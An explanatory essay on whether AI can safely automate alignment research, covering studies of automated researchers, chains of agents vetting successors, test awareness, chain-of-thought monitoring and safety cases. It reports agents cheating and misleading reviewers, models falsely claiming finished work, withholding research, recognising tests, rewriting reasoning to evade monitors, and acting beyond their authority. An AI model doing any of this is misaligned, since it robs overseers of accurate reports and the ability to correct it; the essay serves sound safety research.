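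Carlsmith developed the idea further in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He defines an "alignment MVP" as AI that safely performs every mental task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He argues that aiming for one is at least as promising as having people align superintelligence directly. An alignment MVP is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, so people who could build the superintelligence could also build the MVP and use it to align superintelligence faster.

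The argument compares two routes but doesn't show that either works. Carlsmith accepts that both might fail, in which case people would have to avoid building superintelligence or find smarter researchers. He also distinguishes an alignment MVP from a complete handover. People could let the AI do research without waiting for their approval, but keep reviewing the work and step in when they found a problem.

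Also in 2025, the AI safety researcher Josh Clymer wrote a plan for an imaginary developer called Magma, whose only aim is to reduce extreme risks. Magma tries to build AI that can replace its human researchers. It hands over the work only if the AI is at least as trustworthy as the researchers and the institutions that hold them to account, and at least as capable, including at judging how the work will affect society. Clymer would prefer that Magma and other developers agree to a long pause, if possible.

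Clymer would have Magma advance as quickly as it can until AI makes AI research more than about three times as fast. Until then, he would spend most of its safety budget on preparation, including protecting the weights, warning the public and getting ready to use AIs as researchers. He calculates that eight months of safety research, sped up tenfold by AI, would produce more than six years of progress.

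This plan depends on Magma noticing the speed-up in time and then being willing to slow down. METR found a 1.9-fold acceleration in benchmark progress at Anthropic in 2026. That figure is not directly comparable with Clymer's, but it suggests that a leading developer may not have long to prepare.

### Which tasks AI could take over

AI can take over a research task much more easily when the result is easy to check. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research on this basis.

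- In the easiest kind, which he calls "number-go-up", researchers try to improve a score. For example, they might try to reduce how often a model gives in to users who pressure it to help with a crime.
- In ordinary science, they judge whether an experiment was sound and whether a hypothesis fits the data. People have a good record of doing this, although it takes more skill than reading a score.
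- In conceptual research, neither an experiment nor a mathematical proof can settle the question, so people have to think it through. One such question is whether a model's good behaviour in tests is any reason to trust it once it has a real chance to take control.

A safety research project usually involves several steps, such as choosing a hypothesis, designing an experiment, writing the code, running it, looking for mistakes and deciding what the result means. AI already does many of the middle steps. Carlsmith's examples from 2025 include grading a model's answers during training, labelling the parts of a neural network by what they respond to, and searching a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. Choosing the hypothesis and interpreting the result are harder to hand over to AI because there is often no agreed way to judge the answer.

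Forecasting how dangerous a future model will be requires judgement, but people can check many smaller forecasts against what later happens. Carlsmith therefore thinks forecasting could be a good way to train AI to help estimate risk.

Carlsmith suggests giving AI the research that people can check by experiment or proof, and then using that research to develop better ways of checking the rest. For example, AI could run thousands of tests of whether a human judge reaches the right answer more often after hearing two AI systems argue opposite sides. If a method like this works on questions with known answers, people have some reason to use it on questions whose answers aren't known. But such methods may have limits. Carlsmith doubts that ordinary online workers could judge new research in string theory, even with AI help.

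### Automated researchers with a score to improve

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how well AI does the easiest kind of research. The study, done mostly at Anthropic, covered ten kinds of misbehaviour that public tests already measure, including deception, power seeking, invented facts and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain a small open model to stop doing it.

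1. Four other agents surveyed the existing research and shared what they found.
2. Each research agent chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. An automated monitor rejected the method if it used test data or copied answers from a more capable model.
3. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip.
4. A separate program scored the model, and the agent shared the result with the other four. It then tried another method, for up to 48 hours.

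For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the agent had achieved:

share = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 40 to 70 out of 100 would achieve half of the possible improvement. Chen and colleagues combined the results of the three to five tests for each kind of misbehaviour with a geometric mean, so that neglecting one test would sharply lower an agent's score. If an agent achieved shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.02 of the possible improvement on three tests, the ordinary average would be 0.34 but the geometric mean would be 0.17. They also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

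The agents reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour. Their leading methods worked on a test the agents had not been told about and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The models also behaved better in almost all of the longer conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the misbehaviour.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety research each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten kinds of misbehaviour, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass the best human idea.

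Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The human researchers had one attempt and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each problem. The highest of 150 scores will usually partly reflect luck. Researchers at leading AI companies might also have had better ideas than the participants.

But the agents did no better when they started from a human idea, which suggests that they didn't need a person to choose their direction on problems like these. They relied heavily on earlier human work, though. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods were versions of the same known approach. When Chen and colleagues made them look for more original methods, the resulting model did much better in the long conversations about power seeking and worse in those about sycophancy.

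The agents were also cheap to run, at about $4 an hour each. Five of them working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips used for training, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one human researcher's time.

A smaller experiment came closer to what a developer would have to do at a gate. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model (158 on Epoch AI's index, against Sonnet 5's 156). Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set raised the early version's score on an automated safety audit to 65 percent, not far below the 72 percent scored by the version Anthropic released.

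This shows that a weaker model can do useful safety work on a stronger one. But the difference in capability was small, and the early version had already received some alignment training. The audit also measured only the ten problems that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would last through extended training on other tasks, which is how developers often make models more capable.

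Chen and colleagues found cheating by agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, but eight had tried to mislead the automated reviewer. No cheating was detected in the methods reported in the results. The true rate could be higher, since the final check for cheating used the same model as the agents. Chen and colleagues also warn that a system trying harder to avoid detection might tamper with the scoring.

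### Automated researchers without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a much less defined task. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and one or two of the researchers who wrote the paper then graded the agent's work as if reviewing it for the conference.

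One question was how to understand and control the personas that language models adopt, which is close to alignment research. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed too much for the model's predictions to be reliable. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and access to the internet and to chips for experiments.

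The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for matters such as a software bug and a deadline extension. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

The research was poor, and the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to those of the human researchers, but abandoned the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

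Criticism did not help the agents much. They repeatedly asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and these reviews found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when a good researcher might have started again with a better design.

Kirgis and colleagues did not find agents hiding or misrepresenting their results. The agents reported failed experiments openly, so the problem was poor judgement rather than dishonesty. A developer that relied on them for safety research could still be misled if it took weak experiments that found nothing as proof that there was nothing to find.

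Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had done the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one company's model. Newer models might do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them on more papers.

The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did well in the study by Chen and colleagues and badly in this one. The studies differ in many ways, but the most likely explanation is that the agents in Chen's study had a score to show which ideas to keep, while the agents in this one had to decide for themselves whether an idea had failed or they had tested it badly. In 2026, then, a developer could have AI search for ways to fix a known, measurable fault, but still needed people to decide which faults mattered and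 to interpret the experiments.

### Whether AI speeds up capability research more

AI companies publish figures on how much of their own research AI does, but these are hard to check. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's software in May. In July OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page safety document for these models does not mention this contribution.

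Neither figure separates capability research from safety research, so neither shows which of them AI speeds up more. The share of code is not the share of research either, because writing code may be a small part of a project. If AI does a fraction f of the work s times as fast and people do the rest at their usual speed, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The table shows how this applies to three hypothetical projects that would each take people ten weeks without AI. In each project, AI does the engineering ten times as fast as people would, but people still choose the direction and judge the results.

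| Project | Engineering | Judgement | Time with AI | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving a score | 9 weeks | 1 week | 1.9 weeks | 5.3 times |
| Testing a new hypothesis | 6 weeks | 4 weeks | 4.6 weeks | 2.2 times |
| Mostly conceptual research | 3 weeks | 7 weeks | 7.3 weeks | 1.4 times |

Capability research probably has more projects like the one in the top row than safety research does. Most of the successes that Kirgis and colleagues list for automated AI research are like this, such as training a small language model faster than the best human attempt. Safety research has some too, as Chen and colleagues showed, but it also has to deal with dangers that nobody knows how to measure yet.

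A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* thinks this disadvantage may be permanent. Companies can ultimately judge capability by results such as revenue, whereas people have to judge alignment themselves and may get it wrong. Capability researchers can also recover from their failures, but a bad enough alignment failure might be final.

Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that capability research also includes work that is hard to judge. Companies want AI to do this work, and research in other sciences, so they have a commercial reason to develop better ways of checking it. But he worries that these methods might come too late to help.

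Faster thinking also helps less when experiments take a long time to run. Chen and colleagues could test many ideas because each training run lasted 30 minutes. Five machines running continuously could complete 14,400 such runs in a 60-day waiting period. But some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and the same machines could complete only 60 five-day tests in that period. Chen and colleagues suggest training AI to predict which experiments are worth running, but checking how good those predictions are would still require running a fair number of the experiments.

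A developer that builds a good automated safety researcher will also struggle to keep it from being used for capability work. Leike acknowledged in 2022 that a similar system, or even the same one, might speed up AI research in general. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* considers a company that builds a tool better suited to capability research but uses it only for alignment. The company would need tight security and strong discipline, because it could make money by using the tool for everything. Exempting safety work from a waiting period creates the same temptation.

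### Whether alignment has to come first

Critics argue that these plans assume what they are supposed to achieve. In *The Compendium* (2024), Leahy, Alfour and colleagues say that plans to solve alignment step by step with AI contain an "ordering error", because developers need aligned AI before they can use it safely and effectively for this work. They argue that proponents assume the alignment problem will be solved at some point but don't explain how.

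Leahy and colleagues imagine AI systems that do the equivalent of decades of human research on alignment. People would have to check the results for mistakes and deception, because they could not trust the AI unless they had already aligned it. Leahy and colleagues compare the reviewers to preschool children reviewing the work of a million Einsteins. Checking might still be faster than doing the research, but checking a single breakthrough could take years.

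*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also warns that a system that learned to be friendly in training may not stay friendly once it has new options.

The usual reply is that a developer can start with systems too weak to do great harm. It doesn't have to trust such a system, because it can check the system's work and limit its access. Chen and colleagues did both by keeping the unseen test data out of the agents' reach, approving the code before each run and having a separate program do the scoring. An agent with bad motives could have wasted their time, but it would have had trouble passing off a useless method as a good one, because the retrained model had to behave better in tests the agent did not control.

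An AI system can give some useful help with safety research before it is aligned. An untrusted system can find a flaw in a program, and anyone can confirm the flaw by running the program. It can also suggest a training method, and researchers can measure the effect. Each success gives the developer slightly better tools for making and checking the next system, so the developer can start doing the work that alignment requires before it has a system it fully trusts.

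The reply does not show that the process can continue all the way to superintelligence. Suppose a developer goes through six generations, using each to help align the next, and the work has a 95 percent chance of being sound each time. If the steps are independent, the chance that all six succeed is 0.95^6, or about 74 percent. To have a 95 percent chance overall, the developer needs better than 99 percent at each step. Later steps will probably also be riskier, because the systems will be more capable and the work will be harder to check. Better tools from earlier generations could partly make up for this.

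### Where checking and containment stop working

Checks on an AI's safety research first become unreliable when the work has no objective score and people cannot judge it well. For example, a developer might ask an AI whether a new training method would stay safe in a system far more capable than any that exists. The AI could give a long, plausible argument that contains a mistake, even without any intention to deceive. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that such mistakes could leave a developer wrongly confident that it has succeeded.

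An AI that works against its developer makes this worse. It might sabotage safety research, and Carlsmith points out that it might also deliberately hold back good research it could have done. Checks can catch bad work, but they do much less to reveal work the AI has withheld. If a hundred agents fail to find a way to detect deception, their developer may not be able to tell whether the problem is too hard or the agents did not try.

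Carlsmith sees three ways around this. AI systems at the necessary level of capability might turn out not to scheme, developers might learn to detect and prevent scheming, or they might find a way to get good research even from systems that scheme. He finds the last option frightening because it would depend on very reliable methods for judging the research. The other two require the developer to know something about the system's motives, which brings back part of the problem that Leahy and colleagues describe.

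Containment also gets weaker as the work becomes more important. An agent can retrain a small model inside a sealed environment, but to do a leading developer's main safety research, it might need access to the newest model's weights, the training software and a large share of the company's chips. These would also be useful to a hostile system. The developer could split the work among many agents and give each one little access, but then no agent could examine the whole system, and people would have to combine the results.

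Above the danger threshold, failed containment could be fatal. Some developers might accept this risk if trial and error had worked well so far. A 2025 post on Anthropic's alignment blog describes a view of this kind, which it calls "Bumpers". On this view, developers may be able to align early AGI adequately through repeated testing and correction, without deep breakthroughs or a full understanding of why their methods work.

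The post admits that this approach largely gives up on confident, principled arguments for safety. It also warns that reusing the same tests can undermine them. Suppose a developer retrains a model until it passes a test for deception. The retraining may have removed the deception, or it may have produced a model whose deception the test can't detect. Fresh tests reduce this risk, provided the developer doesn't retrain against them as well.

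Before building each new generation of AI, a developer has to decide which safety tasks it can still check and which would require it to trust the AI. If the next step depends on a task it cannot check, the developer has to hold back until people have done that work themselves or found a way to check it. Carlsmith thinks safety research done by AI would be valuable even then, because it could produce evidence of how hard the safety problem is. That evidence might persuade other developers and governments to hold back too.

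## Deciding whether the next system can be trusted

A developer that has AI do its safety research must eventually decide, based on the results, whether the next system is safe enough to use. That system will also be used for research on the one after it. If the developer wrongly approves it, they will be relying on an unsafe system to identify dangers in its successor.

### The chain from one agent to the next

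*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a May 2026 paper by four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes this plan as a chain. It starts with Agent 0, the first AI system to do much of the research. Agent 0 and human researchers gather evidence on whether Agent 1 is scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden objective. If the evidence that it isn't scheming is good enough, the developer puts Agent 1 to work, and it helps gather the evidence on Agent 2. The developer hopes to continue like this up to superintelligence, with AI doing more of the work at each step.

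Each link produces a safety assessment, an overall estimate of how likely the next system is to be unsafe. Bowkis and colleagues want this estimate to be both low and calibrated. Calibrated means that among many systems that a developer assigns a 1 percent risk, about one in a hundred is scheming.

The chain can't begin unless Agent 0 is free of scheming, and people have to establish this themselves because there is no earlier system they trust to do it. It helps that Agent 0 can be fairly weak and that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because it tends to show up as intentions written out in their reasoning or as obviously deceptive behavior.

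Each later link needs four things.

1. The agent now doing the research is not scheming, so the developer was right to approve it.
2. The next agent is only a little more capable, so the current one and its human colleagues can solve whatever new problems it brings.
3. People can judge the current agent's research well enough to know how much it proves.
4. The assessment shows a low risk, and the developer stops if it doesn't.

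Even an honest agent can produce research that nobody is able to judge. Bowkis and colleagues therefore want anyone assessing Agent 1 to check whether it is scheming and also to estimate whether people will be able to judge its research on Agent 2.

Sabotage could break the chain, and so could a failure to find any way to align the next agent, though the developer would at least know about that failure. Bowkis and colleagues focus on honest mistakes that nobody notices, which could lead the developer to approve a scheming agent.

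### How honest research can mislead

Some research tasks are "fuzzy", with no clear test of success. These can still be easy to supervise. For example, people rarely misidentify a picture of a bus, even though nobody can say exactly what makes it one. Fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise when human judgement is systematically flawed, because asking more people will not correct a mistake they all make.

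Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, an invisible substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light, although they lacked evidence for it. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to abandon the aether. Physics recovered because physicists could keep testing the idea, and nothing terrible happened while they were wrong. A developer that wrongly trusts a scheming superintelligence may not have years to discover its mistake.

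Part of judging an AI system is deciding what a test result means. Researchers would like to know whether the system would seize power if it could, but they can't give it the chance. They have to study proxies, things they can measure and hope are related to alignment. They might test the system's honesty, look for signs of deception in its internal activity, or experiment on a "model organism", a weaker model deliberately trained to misbehave. Somebody then has to judge how far the result applies to the real system. A technique that removes deception from a model organism may not work on deception that a stronger system developed by itself.

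Researchers also have to combine the evidence. Suppose Agent 0 has written ten papers, each giving a reason to believe that Agent 1 is not scheming. Ten papers would be very reassuring if they could be wrong only for unrelated reasons. But they may all rely on the same theory of why AI agents behave as they do, and if that theory is wrong, all ten could be wrong. The risk would then be much higher than it looked, even if Agent 0 was honest about the uncertainty in each paper.

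These connections can change suddenly. For example, many results may assume that a model can't influence its own training. If a new agent learns to influence its training, every paper that relied on that assumption becomes doubtful at once.

A developer could ask an agent to pick the few papers that matter most, which would leave fewer connections to worry about. But the developer would then have to trust the agent's choice, and choosing is another fuzzy task. Deciding which research to do is also fuzzy, because every experiment may be sound even though nobody has studied the most important danger.

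### Why people may miss an AI's mistakes

Human safety research has the same weaknesses, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect more trouble when AI does the work.

1. Training favours mistakes that people miss. Developers train AI partly on human approval. If reviewers notice a mistake, training discourages it, but if they don't, the mistake may earn a reward.
2. AI makes unfamiliar mistakes. Reviewers know how human researchers tend to go wrong. An AI might give a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model taking the test, which few people would do or think to check for.
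3. AI researchers are alike. A thousand copies of one model share the same weights and training, so they probably share blind spots too.
4. There is much more research. Reviewers have to hurry, and a larger body of work contains more hidden connections between results.
5. People may be unable to follow the arguments. A solution for superintelligence could depend on concepts that no human has, and then no reviewer could find the error.

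These problems grow as people hand over more of the work. At first, agents run experiments while people set the goals and write the safety assessment. Later, agents may propose the goals and write the assessment too, while people act more like a funder reviewing a grant's results. If an agent then designs a flawed measure of honesty, every experiment that tries to improve the score will inherit the flaw.

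Models already misreport work that is too hard for them. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible programming tasks 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29 percent of samples. People can catch many of these failures today, but doing so is harder when they can't check the work by running a program.

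The argument includes no estimate of how often an undetected error would lead to disaster. Human reviewers did find the faults when Kirgis and colleagues had agents do open-ended research, which is some reassurance. But those reviewers had already studied the same questions themselves, and nobody will have already studied the questions given to an agent more capable than any before it.

AI researchers also have an advantage over human ones, because a developer can rerun them. It can repeat a project with different instructions, or give the same question to another company's model, and check whether the conclusion changes. Models from different companies probably share fewer blind spots than copies of one model, although they learn from much of the same text.

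### Errors across steps and across tests

Small risks add up over a long chain. Take ten steps, with a 2 percent chance at each one that the developer wrongly passes an unsafe system. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one such error is

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18 percent

With a 5 percent chance at each step, it is 40 percent.

Several tests of the same system, on the other hand, can make the risk at one step very small. If five independent tests each miss 20 percent of unsafe systems, all five together miss only 0.2^5, or about 0.03 percent. But suppose there is also a 5 percent chance of a flaw that all five tests share, and that this flaw lets any unsafe system through. The share that the developer should expect to miss is then

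0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^5 ≈ 5 percent

Nearly all of this risk comes from the shared flaw. Adding a sixth test with the same flaw would barely help, but halving the chance of the flaw would roughly halve the risk.

Suppose four in ten new systems would be unsafe. If the tests miss 5 percent of these, the developer approves an unsafe system at 2 percent of steps, which gives the 18 percent risk over ten steps. Without the shared flaw, that risk would be about 0.13 percent.

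An unsafe system gets through only if every test misses it. Correlation between tests makes this more likely, because a shared flaw makes them all miss it. A chain, however, breaks if any step goes wrong. If the average risk per step stays the same, correlation between steps makes a break less likely, because the errors are concentrated in fewer chains.

For example, suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the developer's whole approach is wrong. If it is wrong, each step has a 40 percent chance of error, and if it is right, there are no errors. The average risk is still 2 percent per step, but the chance of at least one error in ten steps is only about 5 percent.

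That is less reassuring than it seems, because if the approach is wrong, the developer will almost certainly make an error, on average by the second or third step, and its later checks will be poor at catching it. An error can also lead to others, because the unsafe agent will then help assess its successor.

### Two remedies that are not ready

Developers can't safely learn these judgements from disasters, so Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents have to make them well the first time. Rewarding answers that people approve of won't be enough, because people's approval is unreliable here. Bowkis and colleagues discuss two alternatives.

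Under generalisation, developers train an agent on tasks that people can mark and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks they can't. For example, they might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent will only have learned to predict the results of bad tests. And to check whether the skill had carried over, people would have to judge the agent's experiments, which they can't do reliably.

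Some people expect the skill to carry over anyway as developers train models on more tasks with checkable answers. Models have, after all, become good at fuzzy tasks such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that developers could train for good writing more or less directly because people can recognise it.

Scalable oversight tries to improve the marking by breaking a hard question into smaller ones that people can judge more reliably. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue over a claim until they reach a point on which the whole argument depends, and a person judges that point. Some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy, though, such as how much an experiment on a model organism reveals about Agent 1. Existing methods also lack a good way to combine the answers. A debate can treat them as steps in a logical argument, but a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend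 on one another.

Researchers can start testing these remedies now. In one experiment that Bowkis and colleagues propose, novices judge questions that experts can answer, and researchers measure how much each method helps them. In another, one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team looks for them with AI help. A developer could use the share of errors found to estimate how much its reviewers miss. The estimate would probably be too low, because reviewers may have more trouble with mistakes that nobody thought to plant.

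### Whether people can leave the process

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist and game theorist Conitzer (2026) rejects the last stage of the plan, arguing that fully automating alignment research seems a contradiction in terms. If people build an AI to do all the remaining alignment work, building that AI is the last alignment work they do. Whether it is aligned with humanity is settled by the time they step back.

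He doubts that people could do this last piece of work well, because they don't know what they are preparing for. In October 2026 he joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which developers should let AI improve itself. The suggestions ranged from fixing security flaws to deeply understanding alignment, and included preventing AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes.

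Conitzer thinks the answers varied so much because the participants were imagining different futures. In one, AI becomes far better at digital work but stays mostly within computers. In another, it runs factories and robots but still thinks in terms that people understand. In a third, people can't grasp its ideas, and asking for their opinion would be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey.

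Keeping a person formally in charge of the decision may not help. Conitzer compares that person to a judge deciding on bail who sees that a computer has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges tend to defer to such a simple system, people will find it hard to contradict a superhuman AI's assessment of an even more capable one.

The best reply is that the last system people align by themselves only has to be trustworthy enough to continue the research and correct its own mistakes. This is probably much easier than aligning a superintelligence, as Greenblatt argued against Rogero. People can also stay involved after that system takes over most of the work. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, people still review the results and steer the research at a late stage. When they refuse an unsafe successor, they are doing more alignment work.

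This reply holds only while people understand what they are approving and have time to think about it. Conitzer expects that if self-improvement takes off, the work will become too fast and difficult for people to stay involved, so developers would have to keep it slow enough to follow. OpenAI accepts this in principle. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company wrote in September 2026 that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until there is a safe way to do it.

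Conitzer supports some help from capable AI, and thinks even an automated alignment process is better than nothing if self-improvement is going to happen anyway. His objection is therefore serious for a plan in which people stop checking before they know the system is trustworthy, but much less so if they can still understand the work and reject it.

### Models that recognise tests

Test awareness could be a shared flaw that makes five tests unreliable at once. A model that can detect when researchers are testing it can behave well in every test, whatever each one measures.

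OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found in 2025 that models' awareness of being tested affects results. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* describes how they trained models to consult written rules against deception before acting. Covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking rules, fell from 13.0 to 0.4 percent in OpenAI's o3 model. But the models also began to remark more openly in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. When the researchers removed these remarks, covert actions increased, and when they added more, covert actions fell. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising tests rather than becoming more honest.

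Recent models often recognise when they are being tested. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found signs of this in 41.1 percent of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model was reasoning at length. OpenAI reports more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to documentation Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. In an AISI simulation, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assigned task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards were off, and that knowing the setting was simulated may have affected the model's behaviour. A model might break a rule because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Evaluators therefore can't correct for test awareness just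 by assuming that every model is worse than its results suggest.

AISI also found that the attacks became much rarer when it told the model that anything not on the list was out of bounds, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Clearer instructions helped, but an agent doing open-ended research will often meet situations its instructions don't cover.

### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

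Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, which gives developers evidence beyond the models' behaviour. An expert told Fortune (2026) that, apart from reading this reasoning, investigators had few ways to work out what OpenAI's agents were doing when they attacked Hugging Face.

GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less reliable as evidence. OpenAI used more than 13,000 tasks to measure how well the model could control what it wrote in its reasoning. Financial Express reports that, at moderate reasoning lengths, Astra followed instructions to alter its reasoning 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. A model with that much control could leave out whatever a monitor might object to. Astra sometimes wrote much less when OpenAI told it that a monitor was reading, and it carried out some successful simulated attacks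 without writing any reasoning.

There is also evidence in Astra's favour. OpenAI says it saw the evasion mostly in tests where it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and it found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Greg Bensinger, 2026) reports that Astra can't yet hide its methods consistently on complicated problems. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many serious misalignment warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. Forkast adds that Astra is easier to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol if the monitor looks only at its actions.

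A model can behave better on average and still be harder to check. Fewer warnings may mean that Astra misbehaved less, or that the monitors detected a smaller share of its misbehavior. The developer has to know which is true to judge accurately how safe Astra is. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged at Astra's launch that progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment.

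In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading this kind of monitoring. It is also the first model OpenAI has released to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement in the company's safety framework. So OpenAI has become less able to read its models' reasoning as they have become more useful for AI research.

The design of future models could make this worse. Astra reportedly uses a "looped" design, which runs information through the same parts of the model several times and could let it do more of its thinking without writing anything down. Several experts told Fortune they were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the design.

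Training can also make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. If the automated grader that assigns rewards can see the reasoning, the model may learn to write whatever earns a high reward. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally let graders see the reasoning in some of its training, and argued that monitoring still worked. Redwood Research, in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, examined the evidence and mostly agreed. Outside review is valuable because a company's own researchers may share its assumptions and its wish for a good result.

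### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

A developer can make its reasoning easier to criticise by setting out its whole argument as a safety case. Engineers in safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI companies did, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

A developer making a safety case for letting Agent 1 do research might claim that the agent can't cause serious harm in that job. The developer would support this with narrower claims, such as that the agent isn't scheming, that it can't get out of its test environment, and that monitors would notice if it tried. Each claim needs its own evidence. A critic can ask whether the argument would still hold if one claim were false, or whether several claims depend on the same assumption.

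On 29 September 2026, after its agents had repeatedly got past restrictions, OpenAI published guidelines for making safety cases before large reinforcement learning runs. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would track how often models recognise tests and decide what level of recognition should block further work. They would also keep automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning, and store records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. The guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the model's later use inside the company or by customers.

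Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, could each veto a training run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that a run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time. Separate vetoes are useful only if the managers judge the evidence independently. If they all rely on the same summary, they may all make the same mistake.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It concedes that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI followed them fully, but doubts that they would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also treat any attempt by a model to do something forbidden as an incident, even if a safeguard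 stopped it.

Even a well-organised safety case can combine its evidence wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues mention that it could help to draw up a network of probabilities showing which pieces of evidence depend on which others. But the network can include only the dependencies that somebody has noticed.

By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before each new stage of a model's use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also acknowledges that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it depends heavily on containment and monitoring. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access. According to IT之家, training stopped for 11 days in September, and staff can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds.

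These measures can protect OpenAI from an agent that might be misaligned, but they don't make the agent's research trustworthy. To use an agent's work to approve its successor, OpenAI still has to check the work or find good evidence that the agent isn't scheming.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become less lazy but did not meet the required standard for staying within its authority or for telling users what work it had done. The Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes, reported that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and sometimes went ahead without asking permission.

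The decision shows that a leading developer will cancel a launch over poor alignment results. It is weaker evidence that the tests would catch a dangerous model, because GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were visible, and a model that hid its faults better might have passed. The decision was also about release to customers, for which Jain said OpenAI's bar was extremely high, whereas automated safety research takes place inside the company.

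According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI planned to look for the root cause of the deceptive behaviour and then train the same base model further, rewarding it for correct behaviour. OpenAI may be able to fix the cause if it finds it, but if it only retrains the model until it passes the same tests, the pass will be much weaker evidence that the model can be trusted.

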